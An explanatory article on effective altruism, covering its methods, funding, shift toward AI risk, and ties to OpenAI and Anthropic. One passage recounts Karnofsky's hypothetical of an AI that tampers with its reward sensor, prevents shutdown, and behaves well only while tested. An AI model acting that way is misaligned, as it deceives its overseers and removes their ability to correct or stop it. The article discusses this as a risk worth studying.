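# Effective altruism, its public reputation, its part in AI risk concerns, and what p(doom) estimates mean

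## What is effective altruism?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then do it. It grew up around charities that fight poverty and disease, but many of its members now think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. In the autumn of 2026, after a series of public warnings about AI, the Trump administration and some Silicon Valley investors accused the movement of spreading alarm. EA has no leader or spokesperson to respond. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads one of its main charities, acknowledged in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

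The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders, proposed a two-part definition in *Defining effective altruism*. The first part is research that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, where "good" tentatively means everyone's wellbeing, counted impartially. The second is using the results to try to improve the world. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit that supports the movement without directing it, makes the same division between a research field and a practical movement in its *Press kit*. *Definition of EA* (2018), an earlier statement in CEA's name, compares effective altruism to science, which is also a project and not a fixed set of doctrines. On this account, a person can take part without believing that everyone always has a duty to maximise the good.

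The term "effective altruism" (EA) commonly covers a question, a method and a community. The question is how to do the most good with limited resources. The method usually relies on cost-effectiveness estimates and probabilities. The community has used this method to reach particular answers, and it has its own charities, funders, conferences and online forum. A donor can follow the research on malaria charities without joining the community or sharing its members' views on AI, so any count of "EA money" depends on whether it includes such donors.

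### The drowning child and the first organisations

The movement's main intellectual ancestor is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who published the essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1972. Singer imagined a passer-by who sees a child drowning and can save the child, but would ruin their clothes. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should do it. The reason seems to be that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. This principle doesn't depend on distance, so it applies equally to a child in another country who will die of a preventable disease. Singer concluded that people in rich countries should give up much more than the value of a set of clothes to help.

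Besides its moral premise, the argument depends on a donation saving a life as reliably as wading into the pond does. Singer's essay did not identify which charities could do that, or at what cost. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones that do the most good per dollar. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP that earlier evaluators had looked at overheads and executive pay, whereas GiveWell tried to find out how much good an organisation was doing.

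Two years later MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a 2026 newspaper column, Singer recalls that the Oxford group found some charities to be hundreds of times more effective than others. If that is right, the choice of charity matters far more than the size of the gift. Moving $100 from a typical charity to one that is 100 times as effective would do more good than giving the typical charity $1,000. 80,000 Hours, named for roughly the number of hours in a career, later applied the same thinking to choosing a job.

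### Comparing charities

The basic calculation is the cost of one unit of a result, such as a death averted or a year of healthy life. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lists a $6.3 million grant to a health charity, Helen Keller International, to treat infants in Burkina Faso with the antibiotic azithromycin. In a large randomised trial, mass treatment with the drug had reduced child deaths by roughly 14%. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the movement's largest grant-maker and is funded chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

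To convert that percentage into a cost per death averted, an evaluator needs to know how many of the children would die without treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 in every 1,000 would, and that treating 1,000 children costs $20,000. A 14% reduction then prevents between five and six deaths, at about $3,600 each. The evaluator must also judge whether another funder would have paid for the treatment anyway, in which case the donation achieved much less.

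For its own portfolio, the estimated cost of saving a life is usually a few thousand dollars. Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) says that its pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, enough to save over 10,000 lives, or about $5,000 a life. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) expects about 86,000 lives to be saved by grants from a year in which GiveWell directed $427 million, which is also about $5,000 a life. The second figure is rough because the count of lives covers only grants meant mainly to reduce deaths, while the dollar total covers all grants. Both figures are also forecasts from models, even if the trials behind them are good.

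Comparing programmes that do different kinds of good requires a common scale. Coefficient Giving considers a dollar well spent in global health if it creates as much value as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or if it helps save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. GiveWell sets its minimum cost-effectiveness, a multiple of a benchmark, at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything above it, and lowers this minimum when it expects more money. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports a cut from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times, which might lead to about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it would otherwise have passed over. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that money should generally move to the fund where the next dollar would do more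 good, until it would do equal good in either.

### Ranking whole problems

Cost per outcome works when somebody has already tested a programme. To choose between broad problems, such as malaria and pandemic prevention, effective altruists ask about scale (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). They often write these as factors in a product:

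good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness matters because an extra $10 million is a 1% increase for a field that has $1 billion, but doubles the budget of a field with $10 million.

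Strep A, a bacterium best known for causing sore throats, is a good example. According to *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million*, which announces a fund for strep A vaccines, the infection kills more than 600,000 people a year, mostly by damaging the heart valves. That toll is comparable to malaria's, yet strep A research gets far less money, and Berger thinks that an effective vaccine "now looks within reach". Strep A therefore scores well on every criterion. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, acknowledges that this way of choosing leads people to causes that strike outsiders as obscure or exaggerated, because problems that others neglect are almost by definition unconventional.

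### Expected value

Many projects may fail completely. Effective altruists use expected value to compare them with safer ones. A project's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

A hypothetical donor has $1 million to give. At $5,000 a life, mosquito nets would save 200 people, a result treated here as certain for simplicity. The donor could instead fund a research project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 10 million people. The project's expected value is 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1,000 lives, which is five times as much as the nets, but there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the money achieves nothing.

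The ranking also depends on the probability. The two options are expected to save the same number of lives at a chance of 1 in 50,000. At 1 in 100,000, the research is expected to save only 100 lives, half as many as the nets. A trial can measure how well a net works, but it can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 for a disaster that has never happened, so the donor has to rely on judgement.

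Coefficient Giving does not rely only on such calculations. It funds what it calls "riskier hits-based" research and policy work alongside GiveWell's safer grants, though its leaders disagree about why. Berger sees some value in spreading money across different outlooks for its own sake, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness bar already accounts for that.

### Existential risk, longtermism and the rationalists

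An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Funders mostly use the wider category, "global catastrophic risk", in their accounts.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the chief one. If the disaster in the example would also prevent a trillion future lives, and those lives count as much as present ones, the research does more expected good than the nets at any probability above 1 in 5 billion. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical article from 2022, defined longtermism as the belief that unlikely but existential threats are humanity's most pressing problems. That definition combines longtermism, a claim about what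 matters, with a claim about which dangers are real and what anyone can do about them. Longtermism is a reason to work on AI, or on anything else, only when combined with a claim of the second kind.

Longtermists are only part of the movement. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61% favored spending its resources on relieving the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that worry about AI has since grown a great deal, both inside and outside the movement. Singer has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction by AI.

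Outsiders often confuse effective altruism with the rationalist community, which formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Effective altruism has separate roots in the ethics of giving, but according to AFP's explainer, the two groups share many members and a habit of reasoning in probabilities.

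### Causes and careers

Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, "the most controversial one". The standard example of poverty work is the Against Malaria Foundation, which has raised $1.14 billion and paid for about 474 million mosquito nets. Work on farmed animals is largely campaigns pressing food companies to improve conditions in their supply chains. Coefficient Giving credits its grantees with improving the lives of more than 3 billion animals, mainly through such campaigns. Work on catastrophic risks covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and, increasingly since the mid-2010s, AI.

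People can contribute through their work as well as their donations. Some take jobs at charities, research groups or government bodies that deal with one of these problems. Others have taken highly paid jobs to donate much of their salary, a strategy called earning to give. Its most famous practitioner was the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison for fraud.

### Size, and where the money goes

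The group of committed donors is small. Giving What We Can passed 10,000 pledgers in August 2025. Its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reported about 1,100 new pledges for the previous year and set a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026. A much larger group gives without a pledge. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) reported that about 86,000 people gave through organisations of this kind in 2025, up from 69,000, but warned that some were counted more than once.

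Moore estimates that these organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, against $1.2 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $1 billion of it and GiveWell for a further $490 million or so. The shares by cause, which are his rough estimates, look very different depending on whose money one includes:

| Share of 2025 money | All organisations | Coefficient Giving only | All except Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
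|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% | 40% |
| Catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Climate | 5% | no separate figure | 10% | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, conceded to AFP in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but said that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI". On Moore's estimates, he is right about the movement as a whole. Global health received about $1 billion, half of the $2 billion. Moore does not separate AI from other catastrophic risks, but all of them together received only about $600 million.

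Some AI funding is probably missing from the data. Moore had no 2025 figures from several funders, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which he thinks still distributes more than $10 million a year. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of grant records, suspected that Coefficient Giving's public database lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If so, a tally of published grants would be too low. But closing the gap in Moore's totals would take about $400 million in missing AI grants, and nothing in these sources suggests a sum that large.

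"Much more" is harder to defend for Coefficient Giving alone in 2025. It spent about $500 million on catastrophic risks and $350 million on global health. Its technical AI safety grants rose to $157 million from $46 million the year before, but that excludes its other AI work, and its total AI spending could be above or below the global health figure. The movement-wide lead for global health therefore depends heavily on GiveWell, which spends nothing on AI and many of whose donors may not consider themselves effective altruists. The share for catastrophic risks had also risen from about 20% in 2024, which further weakens Robinson's point.

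In 2026, funding shifted back toward GiveWell's recommendations. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the amount it had set aside for them that year from $175 million to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge, but *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced more in November, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. GiveWell expected its own grants to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. By contrast, Berger had written in March that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not increase dramatically that year.

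These are commitments, and the grants will follow over several years. Coefficient Giving is spending early because it expects much more philanthropic money to arrive, though it concedes in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that this forecast depends on "some extremely volatile assets". In his letter, Berger names the AI boom as a likely source of the new money.

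## How did effective altruists come to worry about AI?

Some people who later joined the effective altruism movement were worried about AI before the movement had a name. Holden Karnofsky met several of them in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and they introduced him to the idea that a very powerful AI might pursue goals at odds with human values. He found the idea interesting but did not think donors should pay for work on it. By 2016 he had changed his mind and made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

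### Bostrom's estimate of future lives

Karnofsky's new acquaintances referred him to an argument by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars, so if ten billion people could live around each one, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if a life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives.

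That was Bostrom's cautious estimate. He also estimated how many human minds there could be if computers could run them. Each star could power 10⁴² operations per second, and a brain needs about 10¹⁷, so there would be room for 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. He cared less about the exact values than about their size.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than faster technological progress, although figures like these seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up settlement by years or decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million extra years of it. A utilitarian who counts future lives equally should therefore try above all to reduce existential risk. Bostrom used the paper's title to mean the loss from delay, but effective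 altruists now often use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*.

### The Singularity Institute and its critic

Bostrom's argument gives a reason to prioritise existential risks, but it doesn't show that AI is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to show that. Karnofsky summarised their case in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. They argued that somebody might build an AI vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. It would probably act to maximise some goal, and humans couldn't stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of the goals an AI could have, so unless its designers took great care, its goal would leave no room for us. The institute wanted to work out how to make such an AI "Friendly" before anyone built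 one.

Karnofsky took the subject seriously. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He just didn't think the institute was a good place to give money, and in 2012 he set out three objections to its case:

- Careful design wouldn't be enough. Even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched it on, because complex plans usually fail without testing.
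- The institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool: it works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides what to do. An agent would act on the answer itself. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which would be much safer.
- The scenario was too specific. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

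Yudkowsky had already argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this too vague to count as an answer.

He also doubted the organisation because it had few endorsements from people with relevant expertise and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

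Supporters often told Karnofsky that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined payoff can justify almost any demand. Yudkowsky and other prominent figures at the institute rejected it too.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any topic this important would have experts, and that if they were ignoring the Singularity Institute, they probably had good reasons. His best guess at one was the difference between tools and agents. He began to doubt this assumption after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no particular argument for dismissing these risks, and were either uninterested in them or afraid of seeming unserious.

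The biggest change came in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how an AI far more capable than humans might escape their control. Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022) credits him with popularising the concern. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but public figures praised it, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher argue that advanced AI would be just a tool. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

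This is mainly evidence about why experts were silent. If most researchers had never thought about the problem, their lack of concern is no reason to dismiss it, but it doesn't show that the danger is real either. Some of Karnofsky's other reasons were about the technology. Progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, made him think people would struggle to see how advanced systems reach their decisions. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, made him think agents might be easier to build than tools.

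Karnofsky had also come to trust effective altruists more, so he gave more weight to their arguments. In a shorter summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he admitted that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

Open Philanthropy judged AI by the movement's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. The case for importance rested on "transformative AI", which Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%.

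Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall. His two main worries were misuse, for example by terrorists or authoritarian governments, and accidents. He illustrated the second with a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. In a video game, it gets more reward by playing well. A more capable system operating in the real world might find that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching it off. It might behave well in testing and do this only later. Karnofsky didn't think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he thought the possible damage was large enough to make the risk a major consideration.

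His biggest reservation had been about tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work could be wasted. By 2016, technical advisers had convinced him that researchers could already make progress on problems like the tampered sensor.

The decision initially committed more senior staff time than money. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle for their opinions and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few well-known researchers it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. By September, Open Philanthropy had made a grant for a new research centre built around Russell's work, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*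 reported.

Four years later, Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, published *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. These were his own judgements, but they let readers compare the risks, and he ranked AI well above every other danger.

### Two routes to the same conclusion

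Two arguments lead to the view that AI should get a large share of charitable money. Bostrom's is based on the interests of future generations, while the other is based only on those of people alive now and works only if there is a sizeable chance of catastrophe within their lifetimes.

The second route is a short calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next few decades. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected toll is 80 million deaths. A $10 billion programme that cut the chance by a tenth, to 0.9%, would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's grants save a life for about $5,000. The AI programme would match that if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 0.025 percentage points, saving 2 million lives in expectation.

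Counting years of life instead of deaths narrows the gap. Bostrom assumed that each living person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, while a small child saved from malaria might gain 60. On those figures, the AI programme costs about $31 per year of life saved and GiveWell's grants about $83. The calculation leaves out future generations, so one can accept it without being a longtermist. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* also argues that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning may be enough to justify a focus on AI.

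The probabilities here are invented, and the strength of the argument depends on the estimates that replace them. If the $10 billion lowered the risk by just one in a billion, it would save eight living people in expectation, which would be a terrible use of the money. The programme would still be worthwhile on Bostrom's route, because one billionth of 10²³ potential lives is 100 trillion. Someone who takes the second route can therefore change their mind on learning that the risk is small or that nobody knows how to reduce it, whereas the numbers on the first route are so large that such discoveries hardly matter.

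The routes can also lead to different policies. Bostrom noted that people alive today might benefit enormously from advanced technology, for instance if it cured ageing, but only if it arrived before they died. Someone who cares only about people alive today has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that the technology comes too late to help them, while someone who counts all future generations should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

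### Is AI still neglected?

AI scored well on neglectedness because almost nobody worked on its long-term risks. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early review by Coefficient Giving, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a three-year programme of research grants. Together these came to roughly $5 million a year, so another $1 million a year would have increased the total by nearly a fifth.

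Karnofsky worried even then that Musk's gift and the attention around *Superintelligence* had made the field too crowded. He decided they hadn't, partly because leading AI researchers still had little incentive to work on the risks.

The field is much larger now. Coefficient Giving alone spent $157 million on technical AI safety grants in 2025, so an extra $1 million would add only about 0.6%. By the movement's own formula, AI's neglectedness has fallen about thirtyfold, and more counting other funders. An extra dollar does as much good as before only if the other two factors, scale and tractability, have risen enough to compensate. A shorter wait for transformative AI can't compensate alone, because raising the chance that it arrives within 20 years from 10% to 100% is only a tenfold increase. The rest would have to come from a higher estimate of the danger or from better opportunities to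 reduce it.

AI safety is still a small field compared with work on other global problems. The $157 million is about a third of what GiveWell directed in the same year, and GiveWell is only one funder of global health. In 2025, 80,000 Hours thought the amount of work on AI risk was "fairly limited". AI risk is therefore still neglected, but the case for calling it neglected is much weaker than it was in 2016.

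### How members' priorities moved

In the first EA Survey, in 2015, global poverty was clearly the top cause. It was still first in *EA Survey 2020*, with AI risk and research into choosing causes roughly tied for second. Jamie E and David_Moss (2024) reported in *EA Survey* that poverty and AI were the two highest-rated causes in 2022. In 2023, respondents to a supplement to *EA Survey* said, on average, that the movement should give 30% of its resources to global health and 23% to AI.

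By 2024, support for the two causes had become about equal. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) found that 35% of respondents considered AI a top priority, against 30% for global health and poverty. About 70% gave each cause one of the two highest ratings. The survey also shows that the 61% and 35% in Peter Singer's column are the average shares of a budget that respondents would give to present suffering and to long-term causes, not shares of members.

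The trend could reflect people changing their minds or different people joining. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* warned that average ratings can't separate the two. Other surveys suggest that many people did change their minds. According to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. Each group made up a little under a quarter of all respondents.

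*Have EA priorities changed over time* compared the 2015 and 2017 surveys. In 2017, people who had joined by 2013 were far less likely than later recruits to rank fighting poverty near the top. In 2015, however, longer-standing members had favoured it more than newcomers did. So the early members hadn't always preferred other causes, though some of those who cared most about poverty may have left.

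Highly engaged effective altruists favor longtermist causes much more than less engaged ones do. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would have given 39% of resources to longtermist causes and 30% to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would have given 30% and 46%. A separate survey, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, casts some doubt on this pattern. Its sample was almost entirely highly engaged members, and its results did not support the idea that they put longtermist causes first.

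It's harder to tell which of the two routes members took. Pedersen and Moss found that support for AI work rose between 2022 and 2024 while agreement with longtermism slipped slightly, which suggests that recent converts may be thinking about people alive today. However, respondents who gave AI a high rating were also more likely to be longtermists. They also wanted to give more to the survey's "longtermist" category, but that category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so someone who feared dying in an AI catastrophe might have chosen it.

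### 80,000 Hours and the charge of bait and switch

The careers charity 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also researching careers in other fields. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. It would keep its old articles online and still list some jobs unrelated to AI, but do "little to no" research into such careers. The charity thought that AGI might arrive by 2030 and that governments had not yet settled the rules for it. In early 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it had come to think 2030 to 2035 more likely.

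Some members objected. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* said the change might be justified but expressed unease that the charity had made it with so little input from others. Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done", when comparing causes was supposed to be the core of effective altruism. Arden Koehler replied for the charity that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but an organisation that has stopped researching other problems is less likely to notice if one of them becomes more important.

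Harsher critics accuse the whole movement of a bait and switch, attracting people with mosquito nets and then steering them towards AI. The gap between more and less engaged members fits that description, as does the fact that many people shifted their focus away from global poverty after joining.

Defenders reply that effective altruism has always tried to find where money and time do the most good, even when the argument leads to strange conclusions, and that it never promised to support a particular cause. 80,000 Hours denied that its values had changed and called its new strategy "a values-driven response to a changing world".

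Karnofsky's history supports the defenders. He publicly advised against funding the Singularity Institute, then published his reasons for changing his mind, which people hiding their real aims don't usually do. The movement also didn't abandon the poor, since global health still received about half of its money in 2025. But the reply is less convincing for those who were already worried about AI in 2007, because their concern didn't grow out of work on malaria.

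When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, it still went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, partly because the book would increase its reach and encourage readers to think about their impact, which would also serve its new goals. The charity said this in its announcement, but newcomers who pick up the guide for general career advice may never see the announcement.

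## How closely is effective altruism tied to AI companies and safety groups?

Effective altruists have given money to AI companies, invested in them and gone to work for them, and many people in the industry share their worries about AI. Critics often treat all of this as a single connection, but each kind of tie is evidence of something different:

- Grants show what a donor hoped to achieve. They bring influence only if the recipient accepts conditions or depends on the money.
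- Investments give the owner a financial reason to want a company to succeed, but often no say in its decisions.
- Jobs and board seats put people who know the movement's ideas where they can act on them. That doesn't show that they do, or that anyone in the movement directs them.
- Shared ideas are the weakest evidence of a tie, because people can reach the same view independently.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

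In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) attributes most of the expected benefit to the partnership rather than the money. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company or lab that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky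 planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research. An OpenAI announcement from early 2018 lists him on the board.

The OpenAI grant was very large for the field at the time. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, for Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was an endorsement. In his view, Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project by joining its board.

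Open Philanthropy also disclosed a conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said that it relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading labs, so the assessment was not independent. This doesn't show that the judgement was wrong, and OpenAI did become as important as Open Philanthropy expected.

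People with links to the movement were still on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described three of the six directors as having "deep ties" to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the think tank that employed her, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. The case for the third, Adam D'Angelo, was weaker because it rested on business connections, though Semafor added that he had voiced similar concerns about AI. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

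That September, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists and that their dealings with the movement were mostly about AI safety. Since effective altruism has no formal membership, a company can deny that its directors are effective altruists even while they hold senior posts in the movement's organisations.

### Who invested in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company's first major funding round raised $124 million in May 2021, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given millions to effective altruist non-profits, led the round, which valued Anthropic at $550 million before the new money. Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried were also early investors.

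By February 2026 Anthropic's valuation had reached $380 billion. An investor who put in $1 million in 2021 would have bought about 0.15% of the company. Even if later share issues had halved that stake, it would have been worth about $280 million on paper.

Bankman-Fried's investment no longer gives the movement a stake in Anthropic, because the administrators of his bankrupt companies sold the shares to repay creditors. Moskovitz's gain may be very large. A commenter on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the movement's forum, guessed that Moskovitz might have made as much from his unsold Anthropic shares as from founding Asana.

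The founders' own shares could matter more to the movement than these outside investments. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. The pledge doesn't necessarily mean the money will go to effective altruist causes, but another commenter on the forum post estimated that people sympathetic to the movement might hold $5 billion to $30 billion or more of Anthropic stock. Anthropic's valuation has more than doubled since then.

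A third commenter saw this as a conflict of interest for the whole movement. If its members expect Anthropic's success to pay for their work, they may go easy on Anthropic, criticize OpenAI too harshly or favor regulations that suit Anthropic. Even if they don't, outsiders have good reason to discount what they say. The commenter suggested separating donors with a stake in Anthropic from the people who decide on grants. The concern is more serious now that Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring in much more philanthropic money.

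### Is Dario Amodei an effective altruist?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has denied in several interviews that he is a member of the effective altruism movement, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps to shape Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

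The forum post called this dishonest and listed evidence of close ties. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. His sister recalled that he was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, around when it started. Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge, and her former husband is William MacAskill. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

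Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Its three members in 2025 were Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity, Evidence Action, GiveWell has funded for years. Shah's and Bahl's links to effective altruism run through global health, so they are poor evidence that the movement wanted to plant people who fear AI. However, all three connections show that Anthropic looked to the movement for people to hold it to its mission.

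An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied to the post. He thought the Wired quotes were misleading in isolation, though he sympathised with people whose words a journalist might use against them. He called Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but much less so than an actual effective altruist organisation. Daniela Amodei has since offered a better description, comparing the relationship to sharing some of a political ideology's views without belonging to a party.

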